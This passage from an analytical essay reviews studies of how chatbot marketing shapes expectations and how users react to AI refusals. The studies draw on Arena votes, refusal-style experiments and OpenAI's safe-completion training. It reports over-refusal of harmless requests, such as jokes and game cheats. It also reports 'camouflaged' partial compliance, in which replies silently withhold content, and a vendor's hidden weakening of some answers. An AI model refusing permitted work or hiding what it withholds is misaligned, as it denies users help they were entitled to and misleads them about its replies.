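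For those averages, participants rated how far they expected the chatbot to "do something for me", to "take action" and to be proactive about their problem. These statements are partly about ability, but someone who agrees with them also expects the chatbot to act on the customer's behalf. Of the questions in these experiments, they come closest to measuring how far customers expect a chatbot to comply with requests, although they don't cover what a customer would expect after asking for something the company might not want to provide.

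Humanlike wording by itself seems to have much less effect. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented 16 products, including a legal adviser, a language tutor and a self-driving lorry, and wrote two short pitches for each. One used humanlike words such as "know" or "decide", and the other described the same functions plainly. The 954 participants saw pairs of similar products, one pitched in each style, and chose which they would trust more or which would give users better output. Overall, the humanlike pitches had no advantage. Pitches that credited a product with thinking did better than plain ones in the first of the two main studies (p = .001 for the question about personal trust), but the combination of product type and language type seemed to matter more than humanlike wording in general.

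That study measured trust, which is not the same as an expectation of obedience, and nobody in it used the products. The null result still weakens the case for the second step, because most people encounter a vendor's claims in short pitches like these. It doesn't contradict the experiments with Jamie, because Inie and colleagues changed how a text described a product, whereas Crolic and colleagues changed the product's appearance and writing style. The owner of the lettings agency might expect more from an assistant with a name and a face than from one whose brochure says it "understands" tenants.

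Wiles and colleagues tested the phrase "AI employee". Of the 1,261 managers who answered their survey, 857 returned about a week later for an experiment, and the analysis covered the 813 who passed an attention check. The managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Those in human resources reviewed job descriptions, and those in finance reviewed budgets. One group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee.

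Calling the software an employee did not make managers significantly more confident about signing off the documents or significantly more willing to let AI take decisions without human intervention, although managers who had read about the human Alex were much more willing to allow such decisions. If the word "employee" had made the system seem more capable, at least one of these measures should probably have risen. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment did not measure expectations before the review or anything like obedience, but it does not support the idea that the word greatly raises expectations.

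### Does the same performance look worse after a bigger promise?

In the travel experiment, participants who had read a low-competence label rated the chatbot's usability at 4.02 after the chat, against 3.58 for those who had read a high-competence label. They also rated their intention to keep using it higher, at 4.25 against 3.42. An analysis of the words in the chats found no significant differences between the groups, so the label seems to have changed people's judgement of the conversation more than the conversation itself.

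In Oliver's model, this result is a strong contrast effect. The high-competence labels raised expected usability by 0.69 points and lowered perceived usability by 0.44, so perceived usability fell by about 0.64 points for each extra point of expected usability (0.44 ÷ 0.69). The effect of expectations on perceived performance, c, is therefore negative in this experiment, whereas assimilation requires a positive c.

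The averages also show that the chatbot beat expectations in both groups, with scores rising from 2.41 to 4.02 in one and from 3.10 to 3.58 in the other. Khadpe and colleagues therefore mostly demonstrated that a large pleasant surprise produces more goodwill than a small one. That is less useful for understanding refusals, which are unpleasant surprises. If Oliver's equation is right, the result carries over, because the equation gives gaps in both directions the same weight, but the experiment didn't test this.

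A second study, with 20 people per group, used five labels of increasing competence. Intention to adopt the chatbot was 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for a "young student", 3.45 for a "recent graduate" and 3.35 for the trained professional. (The remaining label was "middle schooler".) Contrast predicts this order, but only the toddler differed significantly from any other label, and vendors are unlikely to market an assistant as a toddler. The choice between student and professional is closer to a real marketing decision, but the difference there was 0.2 points and could have been chance.

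Khadpe and colleagues also asked people to rate the published descriptions of five real chatbots, including Replika, a companion app, and Woebot, which offers mental health support. Their competence ratings fell between those of the recent graduate and the trained professional. This put real marketing at the top of the scale, where the experiment found little difference between labels. However, the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

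Other evidence supports assimilation instead. Khadpe and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which users rated an interactive system higher if they had first read a positive review of it, and lower if they had read a negative one. Their own results on warmth are similar. Warmth here means seeming good-natured and sincere, which is about a chatbot's apparent intentions more than its skill. Participants were more willing to cooperate with a chatbot whose label suggested warmth (4.23 against 3.85), and they wrote more to it (101 words per conversation against 82). But after the chat they rated the warm and cold versions as about equally warm. If this extends to refusals, users might be more patient with an assistant described as a companion and less patient with one described as an expert.

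### Angry customers

The experiments with Jamie are closer to a refusal in one respect, because the chatbot fell short of people's expectations. In the fourth of their five studies, Crolic and colleagues measured expectations before the chat and asked matching questions afterwards. Jamie scored 3.88 afterwards and the plain chatbot 4.09, a difference that could be due to chance. But people had expected more of Jamie, so it fell short by an average of 1.62 points, compared with 0.85 for the plain chatbot.

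Only some customers held that against the company. In two of the experiments, half the participants read a more infuriating story, in which customer service had already put them on hold and passed them from one representative to another. These angry customers reacted worse to Jamie. In the third and fifth studies, everyone read an infuriating story, and the results were similar as long as the chatbot left the problem unresolved and didn't warn them about its limits.

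| Angry customers' rating | Plain chatbot | Jamie |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the chatbot, out of 5 (second study) | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Opinion of the company, out of 7 (third study) | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| Intention to buy, out of 7 (fourth study) | 3.57 | 2.73 |
| Opinion of the company, out of 7 (fifth study) | 4.63 | 3.90 |

Calm customers were slightly happier with Jamie (3.44 stars against 3.16), but the difference wasn't significant. In a parallel experiment with a sad story instead of an angry one, customers clearly preferred Jamie (2.53 against 1.90). In one arm of the third study, the chatbot solved the problem, and its name and face then made no difference even to angry customers. A version of Jamie without the face scored 4.69 for opinion of the company, which was between the other two versions and not significantly different from either.

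Crolic and colleagues attribute the pattern to inflated expectations. When a chatbot has a name and a face, people credit it with more capacity to plan and act, so they expect more help, and the same mediocre help falls further short of what they expected. Calm and angry customers both notice the shortfall, but calm customers let it go, while angry ones look for someone to blame and are more willing to punish.

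The evidence for the first half of this explanation is good, since both experiments that measured expectations found them higher for Jamie. The evidence for the second half is weaker. A test of whether expectations carried the effect more strongly for angry customers than for calm ones found no significant difference (an index of 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.16). Among angry customers alone, there was a small effect through expectations, but its interval (0.001 to 0.17) barely excluded zero. The fifth study provides better support, because a warning not to hope for too much removed the penalty for being humanlike.

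The first study, by far the largest, used real conversations with a telecommunications company's chatbot, which every customer saw as the same cartoon woman with the same name. The researchers counted how often customers used the name, as a sign that they were treating the chatbot as human. Among customers who also used angry words, those who used the name more were less satisfied. Customers rated only 34,639 of the 461,689 sessions, which the researchers tried to correct for in their analysis. The result fits the experiments, but this study is the least informative about descriptions because it didn't vary what customers had read or seen.

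In the experiments, people were angry first, whereas a refusal is usually assumed to cause the anger. This difference may matter less in practice, because the owner who asks for the rent letter may already be angry, though with the tenant. Crolic and colleagues cite research in which anger from an unrelated source still made people quicker to blame and punish others. If the same happens with assistants, inflated expectations are most likely to worsen users' reactions on requests where over-refusal is also a risk, such as complaints, disputes and demands for money. No experiment has tested that combination.

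### "AI employee" and the organisation chart

The experiment by Wiles and colleagues has had more press attention than the others, and most of the coverage is misleading. Across all 813 managers, the "AI employee" label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. The headline results come from managers who had said in the earlier survey that their firms list AI agents on an organisation chart or work chart, a group that made up 23% of the survey sample.

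The table compares the "AI employee" label with the "AI tool" label. All figures are changes in percentage points.

| Outcome | All managers | Firms without AI on the chart | Firms with AI on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors found | −0.4 | +1.5 | −7.1 |
| Managers who asked for further review | +2.6 | −3.1 | +22.1 |
| Responsibility managers took themselves | −1.7 | +0.5 | −9.3 |
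| Responsibility they gave the AI system | +3.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |

In firms with AI on the organization chart, managers found 37% of the errors when they thought a tool had written the documents, and about 30% when they thought an AI employee had. The share who asked for someone else to check the work was 50% in the first group and about 72% in the second. Asking for this check earned managers money if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost them money if they had caught more. Managers who read about ALEX-3, the AI employee, had missed more errors, so their requests were more often justified. Commentators who describe them simply as avoiding responsibility overlook this.

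This pattern did not appear with the human Alex, so the effect doesn't come from supervision in general. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the label "AI employee" works only where the firm has made it credible. Managers take it seriously, and feel less responsible for the agent's work, when the agent is already on the company's organization chart, but they dismiss it if the company has never treated software as staff.

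These results call for caution, partly because the subgroup was small. If the 23% share held among those who finished the experiment, it had about 190 people, or a little over 60 per label. The contrast between the two kinds of firm was significant at the 5% level for errors and further review, but not for responsibility. Firms also choose whether to put AI on a chart, and those that do are larger, more often in technology and keener on AI. However, the researchers found that company size, industry and managers' own use of AI didn't reproduce the pattern.

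It is also unclear whether the researchers planned this comparison in advance. Bedard and colleagues registered the trial reported in *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026) before it began. The registration lists the outcomes and the expected sample but doesn't mention organisation charts, and the attached analysis plan is not public. A subgroup chosen beforehand deserves more confidence than one researchers find after learning that the average effect was null.

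The descriptions also differed in more than the word "employee". Managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the software, while ALEX-3 had a name, had been on the team for six months and appeared on the department's chart. Managers might check a new tool more carefully than a colleague of six months' standing, regardless of what either is called. The experiment therefore tested several cues together, which may reflect how firms introduce such products, but it can't show the effect of the word alone.

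#### How the finding changed in the retelling

O’Donnell told readers of MIT Technology Review that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work supposedly came from an AI employee, without mentioning that there was no effect on average or that the figure came from a subgroup. *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) also presented the drop in errors caught as a general result. So did *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary from BCG, the consulting firm that employs several of the researchers. It attributes to "managers" shifts in responsibility of 9 and 8 points that the March 2026 draft reports only for firms with AI on the org chart. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, including Wiles, also omit both qualifications when they list the harms on the website of BCG's research institute.

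Rogelberg adds that participants given the AI employee worried more about losing their jobs and trusted their firms' use of AI less. In the March draft, the label had no significant effect on job insecurity. The draft reports the lower trust as a correlation in its survey, among managers whose leaders describe AI as a teammate, and that correlation could have many causes.

Other accounts were more careful. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, an article for an MIT research group, Krass reported that differences between the groups were generally insignificant and that the large effects came from the subgroup. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* covers a July 2026 version of the paper with a new subtitle, *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*. The article's answer to whether the job title changed anything is "For most managers, barely", so the later version seems to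 have kept the same basic result.

The null result may be the more important half of the findings for the marketing argument. On average, managers who read an explicit statement that their software was an employee reviewed its work about as well as other managers reviewed a tool's. A vendor's slogan is a weaker cue than that statement. The phrase apparently had its effect because the employer had decided to treat the software as staff, and a vendor can encourage that decision but can't make it.

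The survey also suggests that many employers use both framings. Among managers whose firms put AI on a chart, 51% said the firm presents AI as a teammate and 76% said it presents AI as a tool, compared with 24% and 56% of managers at other firms. Many people who work with an "AI employee" evidently hear both descriptions from the same management, so it is hard to guess which one they would have in mind when the software declined a task.

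### Why vendors might boast anyway

A third study by Khadpe and colleagues suggests why vendors don't use modest labels, even if these lead to happier users. Eighty new participants each read one of the four original labels and, without using the chatbot, rated how likely they were to try it and to keep using it. High-competence labels scored 2.95 out of 5 and low-competence labels 1.5. The "trained professional" label, which was both competent and warm, scored highest at 3.35. The "toddler" label, whose users had been the keenest to continue in the second study, scored 1.63.

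A vendor therefore faces a trade-off between winning customers and keeping them satisfied. The high-competence labels raised interest before use by 1.45 points and lowered intention to adopt after use by 0.83 points. These figures come from different people answering different questions, so the difference between them isn't a net effect, but a firm that needs new subscribers would have little reason to choose the modest label. The incentive to boast is even stronger if customers pay in advance and can't get a refund.

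People also seem to be poor at predicting their own reactions. Before use, participants said they would be more willing to cooperate with a highly competent system and to tolerate its errors (2.80 against 1.58). In the first study, participants who had used the chatbot were less willing to cooperate with it if its label suggested high competence (3.69 against 4.39). A vendor that relied on surveys of prospective customers would therefore expect claims of high competence to make users more patient, although the results from actual users suggest the opposite.

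Khadpe and colleagues propose that a product could be presented as a professional to attract people, then introduce itself as a trainee once the conversation starts. That would probably work for the designer, but buyers would learn about the product's limits after signing up.

### How close these experiments come to a refusal

None of the assistants in these experiments declined a request on policy grounds. The travel study came closest, but its workers left questions unanswered only because they were unable to answer them. They had a fixed database of hotels and flights, and replied that they didn't have the information when a question went beyond it. One participant, who had read a label suggesting low competence and high warmth, asked about checked luggage and hotel amenities and got apologies, but later still expressed a strong intention to use the chatbot. Crolic's chatbot handed the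 unsolved problem to a human representative, and the documents that Wiles's managers reviewed were flawed but complete. Inie and colleagues described products that did not exist.

These experiments also didn't directly test expectations of compliance. Their descriptions varied how competent, warm or human the assistant seemed, or what role it had in a firm. No group read that the assistant would follow instructions without objection, or that it was "unfiltered", and then had a request refused. Some of the experiments raised expectations of competence, but that doesn't necessarily raise expectations of compliance.

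A label that suggests competence might still affect reactions to a refusal by changing what users think the refusal means, which these studies could not observe. If an assistant described as a toddler declines to write a letter about rent arrears, the obvious explanation is that it can't. Users are more likely to conclude that an assistant described as a trained professional could have written the letter and chose not to. Reactance theory predicts more anger in the second case, even if users expected both assistants to be equally obedient. To test this, researchers would need to vary the label, have the assistant refuse in identical words, and ask users whether they thought it was unable or unwilling.

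## Studies of how people react to refusals

People do seem to care whether an assistant is unable or unwilling to help. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) found that users rated models lower for both kinds of refusal, but considerably lower when the model declined on ethical grounds. Studies like this one examine refusals, not marketing, so they bear mainly on the third step of the argument, that a refusal contradicts users' expectations. They provide strong evidence that people dislike refusals, but much weaker evidence that disappointed expectations are the reason.

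### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where a user types a request, two models answer it, and the user picks the better answer or declares a tie. Pasch started with 57,477 of these comparisons and kept the 49,938 in which the user made only one request, to exclude cases where the user rephrased a request after a refusal.

To find the refusals among nearly 100,000 replies, Pasch first labelled 3,500 by hand. Pasch labelled a refusal ethical if the reason given was safety, law or propriety, and technical if it was a lack of ability or information. A reply that included one of these concerns but still attempted the task was labelled a disclaimer. Pasch then used the labelled replies to train a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) based on the language model RoBERTa. Its labels matched the hand labels for 88% of the labelled replies held back from training.

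| Type of reply | Share of all replies | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal reduced a model's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by about 21, after adjusting for which models were competing and for the length and relevance of their replies. The classifier's mistakes are unlikely to have created this penalty. Normal answers are so common that the classifier probably labeled some of them as refusals, which would make the penalty look smaller than it is.

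Chatbot Arena usually hides the models' names until the user has voted. Unless a reply revealed its maker, voters couldn't have been disappointed in Grok or Claude in particular, so one vendor's marketing cannot explain the penalty. Voters' general beliefs about assistants still might. Pasch favours an explanation of this kind, in which people treat a chatbot as a conversational partner and take an ethical refusal as a judgement on their motives. But the votes don't measure what anyone expected, and a simpler explanation is that people who wanted an answer voted for the reply that contained one.

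The simpler explanation doesn't account for the gap between ethical and technical refusals, since neither contains an answer. Reactance theory does, because "will not" restricts the user in a way that "cannot" doesn't. However, the two kinds of refusal also follow different requests. If someone asks for today's gold price, and one model declines because it has no live data while the other invents a figure, a vote for the refusal may be a vote for accuracy. Ethical refusals will rarely win votes for that reason. A fair test would require models to decline the same requests on both grounds, which the Arena data can't provide.

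#### Which requests, and in what words

Pasch ran the requests that had drawn ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as hate speech and instructions for crime. It left 70% of them unflagged. Many of these were requests for jokes or for ways to cheat in a video game, so a good number of the refusals were probably over-refusals.

Voters were more forgiving of refusals when the tool had flagged the request. Refusals of flagged requests won 11% of contests and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged ones won 7% and lost 55%. This fits the idea that a refusal disappoints people less when they could have foreseen it. The difference may also arise because both models are more likely to refuse a flagged request, and a refusal does better against another refusal than against an answer. The comparison doesn't adjust for this.

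The wording of ethical refusals also mattered. Each extra standard deviation of length was associated with a 9-point higher chance of winning, and each extra standard deviation of similarity to the user's request with a 1.6-point higher chance. Pasch concludes that models should avoid stock phrases and give reasons or alternatives. The length result supports this less than it seems to, because voters favored longer replies in general, with extra length adding about 8 points across all replies.

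People who vote against a model for refusing won't necessarily stop using it. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used data from the same site, now called LMArena, to model which requests people make and which model serves them best, taking into account that it might refuse. Proprietary models refused more often than open-source ones, yet they kept larger market shares because their answers were better. Their stricter policies mainly left room for weaker open-source models to compete on risky requests. The owner of the lettings agency might likewise lose patience over the rent letter but keep the subscription because the assistant is good at everything else.

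### Ratings of five kinds of reply

In an experiment reported in *Let Them Down Easy!*, researchers asked people directly about their expectations. The researchers wrote harmless-sounding questions and gave each two possible motives. A participant might ask how to light a fire without matches, either as a camper or as someone planning to destroy evidence. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written five replies to each question in advance: full compliance, a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a redirection to a safer topic, and partial compliance. Each of the 480 participants rated eight replies, for a total of 3,840 ratings.

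The ratings below are on seven-point scales and follow from the study's regression estimates.

| Type of reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Perceived transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 |

A flat refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points compared with full compliance, while partial compliance lowered it by 1.41. Partial compliance also had less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal on every other measure, including how likely people were to use the chatbot again.

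#### What "expectation" meant

The researchers then asked what best predicted these reactions. Fit with expectations came first on every measure, with an effect size of .73 for satisfaction, while the user's motive had an effect size of .00. (The effect sizes add up to more than 1, so they aren't slices of a single total.)

The survey's wording makes this much less useful as evidence for the third step than it first appears. Participants rated their expectations after reading the reply, when they were asked how far the chatbot *should* have complied or refused, given the motive. Their answers describe normative expectations, which they may have formed on the spot. They were also asked after reading the reply how well it matched their expectations about what information should be shared. Someone who has just read an unhelpful reply can easily say that it didn't match, whatever they believed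 a minute earlier. As with surveys that ask whether a product was "worse than expected", the answer may be another way of reporting dissatisfaction.

The study offers some evidence that people adjust their standards to the reply they receive. The type of reply predicted how ethically appropriate participants found it (an effect size of .22), but the motive barely did (.0004). The researchers suggest that how models behave shapes how users think models should behave. If so, these ratings can't show what expectations an advertisement had already created.

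#### Why motive seemed not to matter

The near-zero effect of motive is also partly an average of opposite effects. Adding up the coefficients in the study's fuller regression shows that participants with a malicious motive were 0.66 points more satisfied with a flat refusal than those with a benign motive, and 0.62 points more satisfied with a refusal that gave a reason. They were 0.33 points less satisfied with full compliance. Motive made almost no difference to satisfaction with partial compliance.

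The researchers interpreted the same regression in the opposite way, as evidence that users with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals. They based this on the interaction terms alone. But the regression also included a term for whether the chatbot's behaviour was appropriate, which in their design was determined by the motive and the reply together, so the separate terms mean little until they are added together.

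On this reading, people resent a refusal less when they can see a good reason for it. That supports the earlier suggestion that an "AI employee" would annoy its buyer more by refusing to write a lawful rent letter than by refusing to forge a signature. But the effect is small compared with the difference between people's reactions to flat refusals and to partial compliance. The participants were also role-playing, and someone pretending to plan a crime may approve of being stopped when a real criminal would not.

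### Whether an explanation helps

In the ratings above, giving a reason appears to improve satisfaction by about three quarters of a point. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) reports two earlier experiments that compared four styles of denial: a brief baseline that gave no reason, and factual, opinionated and "diverting" denials. One experiment covered requests the model was technically unable to fulfil, and the other covered requests restricted by policy.

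Participants found the baseline denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other styles. They generally liked the diverting style. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, however, redirection did no better than a refusal that gave a reason, so the benefit of changing the subject probably depends on what the model offers instead.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and studied the effect of repeated refusals. In February 2026 they showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. They removed the models' logos so that brand could not affect the ratings. Some answers were true and others were hallucinations (plausible but false). One group saw no refusals, while the others saw either two or four, with or without a reason. The reason was always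 missing or conflicting information, so the experiment tested refusals based on inability but not refusals based on policy.

On a five-point scale, unexplained refusals scored 1.23 when there were two and 1.24 when there were four. Giving a reason raised the score to 1.91 with two refusals but only to 1.41 with four, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Explanations apparently excuse an occasional refusal but become less effective with repetition. If so, a product that over-refuses would benefit more from refusing less than from wording its refusals better.

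Participants also preferred a false answer to a refusal, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Users' dislike of refusals therefore can't come entirely from thinking that they have missed a correct answer. Ratings can also be a poor guide to good behaviour, because a developer who trained a model to maximise satisfaction in this experiment would teach it to guess.

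If surprise made refusals worse, as expectancy violations theory predicts, people who received four refusals should have minded each one less than people who received two. The two groups' scores for unexplained refusals were practically identical. But both scores were so close to the bottom of the scale that a difference had little room to appear, so this is only weak evidence against the theory. Nahar and colleagues also didn't measure participants' expectations beforehand.

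After all 18 questions, participants rated the system on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and said whether they intended to use it again. Surprisingly, although participants disliked the refusals themselves, these overall ratings did not differ significantly between the five groups, including the group that saw no refusals. The exception was people with a strong preference for definite answers, who rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others.

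That matters for the argument about marketing, which is usually about disappointment with a product. Studies in which participants are asked about each reply as soon as it appears, as in *Let Them Down Easy!*, may overstate how much a refusal harms the vendor. But participants in Nahar's experiment had not paid for anything and had no real task to finish by a deadline, so the experiment may also understate the harm.

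### Refusals from a familiar assistant

People who rate prepared replies have little at stake in them. *Beyond the Single Turn*, the study of refusals in mental health conversations, is much smaller but includes people who relied on the assistant that refused them. The researchers surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Only 13 of the surveyed users had been refused by an assistant when seeking support.

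One man said he had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend from newspaper articles and from acquaintances who described wonderful conversations with it. When it refused to discuss something, he reacted with "how dare you? You're my friend". This follows the sequence in the third step, although his expectation came from journalists and other users. An advertisement for an AI companion might have produced the same belief, but nothing suggests that one did in his case.

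Another user regarded the model as a tool and still felt "kind of betrayed" when it wouldn't help him in an argument online. He knew it was a machine with safety rules, but had felt that it was on his side. Calling a product a tool may therefore prevent less disappointment than a cautious vendor would hope, because people who accept that label can still form expectations that contradict it as they use the product.

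Some reactions became milder with time. Across both groups in the survey, participants rated the short-term psychological effect of refusals at 3.49 and the long-term effect at 4.07, on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The man who had thought of ChatGPT as a friend later decided that it had been right to tell him to seek help. Another user switched to Gemini, Google's assistant.

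Participants volunteered for the interviews, and people with a memorable refusal to describe had more reason to volunteer. The researchers also showed them scenarios taken from news reports and Reddit, where bad experiences are over-represented. The interviews are therefore good evidence that expectations can make refusals painful, but they don't reliably show how often this happens.

*Beyond Compliance* comes closest to testing how the role a user gives an assistant affects reactions to refusals. Its 22 participants, who were doing creative writing, accepted refusals more readily when the tone suited them and when the refusal fitted their beliefs about writing and the role they wanted the AI to play. For example, a writer who wants a critic may welcome an objection that would irritate someone who wants a typist. Product framing also suggests a role for the assistant, so it could plausibly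 affect acceptance in the same way. But these writers chose the AI's role themselves, and a role suggested by a vendor may not affect users as strongly.

### Pleasant refusals and recognisable ones

The type of refusal people liked best in *Let Them Down Easy!* is also the hardest to recognise as a refusal. The researchers told GPT-4o to make these replies vague or incomplete and not to mention any limitation. They describe the effect as an "illusion of compliance".

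Partial compliance passed fairly well for full compliance. When asked how far the chatbot had complied, participants rated partial compliance 1.34 points lower than full compliance, and a flat refusal 4.18 points lower. They even rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave its reason (4.41 against 4.25). That difference is too small to mean much, but the honest explanation should have scored much higher. Participants evidently rated transparency by how open a reply seemed, and a reply can seem open if it gives no sign that anything is missing.

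Long-term users may come to see such replies differently. One woman in *Beyond the Single Turn* said that hard refusals, which came with stock apologies, made her feel ashamed. But she preferred them to soft refusals, which continue the conversation while steering it away from the request. She called the soft ones "camouflaged" and said they made it harder to work out what was going on. From a hard refusal, she could at least tell that something she had said was "tripping the system". She had learned to recognise soft refusals through repeated use, which participants who saw partial compliance only once could not do.

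Her preferences weren't entirely consistent, because she also liked how the companion app Replika responded to difficult subjects by apologising and saying it was still learning to talk about them. That response puts the fault on the system and spares the user's feelings. If the real reason is a policy, it is also misleading, and it implies that the app may be able to help later.

The harm from a camouflaged refusal would be practical for the owner of the lettings agency. If an assistant answered the request for a rent letter with general paragraphs on recovering arrears, the owner would probably be less annoyed than by a flat refusal, but might spend half an hour rephrasing a request that the assistant was never going to fulfil. After a flat refusal, the owner could write the letter instead. No experiment has tested whether participants change their ratings after learning that something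 was deliberately left out of a reply. None of these studies covers fallbacks or hidden restrictions, which raise the same problem.

It isn't clear whether people like partial compliance because it hides the refusal. Unlike redirections, these replies hid the refusal, but they also offered more material on the subject the person had asked about, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The Arena votes suggest that the material matters more. Replies with an ethical disclaimer, which state a concern openly and then attempt the task, won 27% of contests against normal answers, compared with 4% for ethical refusals. In Pasch's adjusted estimates, these disclaimers lowered a model's win rate by only about 7 percentage points.

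Replies with disclaimers aren't a perfect comparison, because many of them probably gave users everything they had asked for. Still, there is no good evidence that a vendor has to hide a refusal to make it tolerable. An assistant that tells users what it is leaving out and then helps with the rest might satisfy them nearly as well as one that silently complies in part, and it would avoid wasting their time.

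### From flat refusals to safe completions

Most of these findings concern models that vendors have since replaced. The Arena votes date from roughly 2023 and early 2024, when a typical refusal was a short apology. *Let Them Down Easy!* tested nine models in 2025 and found that the GPT-4 models used flat refusals the most and that partial compliance was rarer than the other kinds of refusal. Partial compliance seemed to be rarer partly because reward models, the automated scorers that developers use in training, often ranked it last.

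OpenAI changed its approach to refusals in August 2025 with GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that the company had previously trained models to decide whether a request was acceptable and either comply fully or refuse outright. This made the result depend heavily on wording. Their example is a request for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance. An earlier model, o3, gave full instructions when the request was worded like an engineering problem but refused outright when the wording was slightly more sinister, although the information requested was the same.

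Safe-completion training judges the reply instead of the request. The model learns to choose between answering directly, giving only general guidance, and declining with a brief reason and some alternatives. During the later stage of training, each reply to a safety-related request receives the reward

r = h × s

where h is how helpful the reply is and s is how well it keeps to the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. In a hypothetical case, a dangerous answer with s = 0 earns nothing, however helpful it is. A flat refusal with s = 1 and h = 0.1 earns 0.1, and a safe reply that solves part of the problem, with s = 1 and h = 0.6, earns 0.6. The model therefore has a reason to find something useful to say even when it can't do what the user asked.

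Reviewers who didn't know which model was which compared GPT-5's and o3's replies to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour. They judged GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of cases and o3 in 32%, and rated more of GPT-5's replies as safe (90% against 85%). GPT-5 was also stronger in other respects, but the gap in helpfulness was similar (53% to 30%) between two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The reviewers were judging other people's requests, so the figures measure how useful the replies were better than they measure how disappointed the original users would have been.

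Safe completion resembles partial compliance, but in OpenAI's published example the user can see the refusal, which is the most important difference here. When asked about the firework compound, GPT-5 first declines to give detailed instructions, lists the kinds of detail it is withholding and gives its reasons. It then suggests standards to consult and offers to draft a checklist for suppliers, so the user still gets some help.

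Other developers' models have also moved away from the bare apology, though not always in ways users are likely to enjoy. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* examines how 16 models, from Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o to GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, replied to 200 harmful requests. The models complied fully with 17% of the requests and partly with 4%. When they declined, they nearly always did so explicitly, and most of them explained that the request was wrong rather than citing a rule they had to follow. They often softened the refusal by offering a safer alternative, but seldom addressed the user's feelings.

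Explicit refusals are easy to recognise, which would have suited the woman who disliked camouflaged refusals. But Arena voters punished refusals most when they gave moral reasons, and the researchers warn that in sensitive conversations such refusals may leave people feeling shamed or provoked. The study used harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether the same models would lecture a landlord about a lawful letter. Nobody seems to have repeated Pasch's analysis on models of this generation, so the current size of the refusal penalty is unknown.

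Safe-completion training also does not guarantee that a model will be open about what it withholds. OpenAI's measure of helpfulness rewards "transparent, well-reasoned refusals", but it also rewards replies that directly fulfill the user's task, and it has no separate term for admitting that part of the answer is missing. If the scorer rates a vague answer as helpful enough, as the participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* often did, the model can earn much of the reward without mentioning that it has refused anything.

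## Disputes over restrictions in deployed products

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with a restriction that the company had designed so that users wouldn't notice it. Within two days Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. Users of a product like this have paid for it, have work to finish, and bring expectations from various sources, so their complaints can reveal reactions that experiments miss. However, a complaint supports the marketing argument only if the vendor promised something that the restriction took away and the user minds more because of that promise. Users seldom say where their expectations came from, though they usually say what they lost.

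### What Anthropic promised with Fable 5

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described Fable 5 as more capable than any model the company had made generally available, and listed software engineering and scientific research among its strengths. It cited a report from the payments company Stripe that Fable had made a change throughout a 50-million-line codebase in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand.

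Anthropic was more cautious about what Fable would agree to do, and released the same underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5, which lacked some of the safeguards, went to a small group of vetted organisations. Fable 5, for everyone else, had safety classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using Claude's output to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer it and the user would get a notice. Anthropic warned that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests and frustrate some people. Buyers could therefore learn far more about fallbacks from Anthropic's announcement than about refusals from Grok's sales page.

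The announcement didn't mention a further safeguard, which Anthropic disclosed only in Fable's system card, a 319-page document about the model's abilities and safety. The safeguard would make Fable less effective on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large language models, and would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison 2026, a blog post). Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would weaken the answer by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it worked, or using a version with a little extra training.

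| Safeguard at launch | What the user received | Notice | Anthropic's estimate of its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | An answer from Opus 4.8 | Yes | Less than 5% of sessions, on average |
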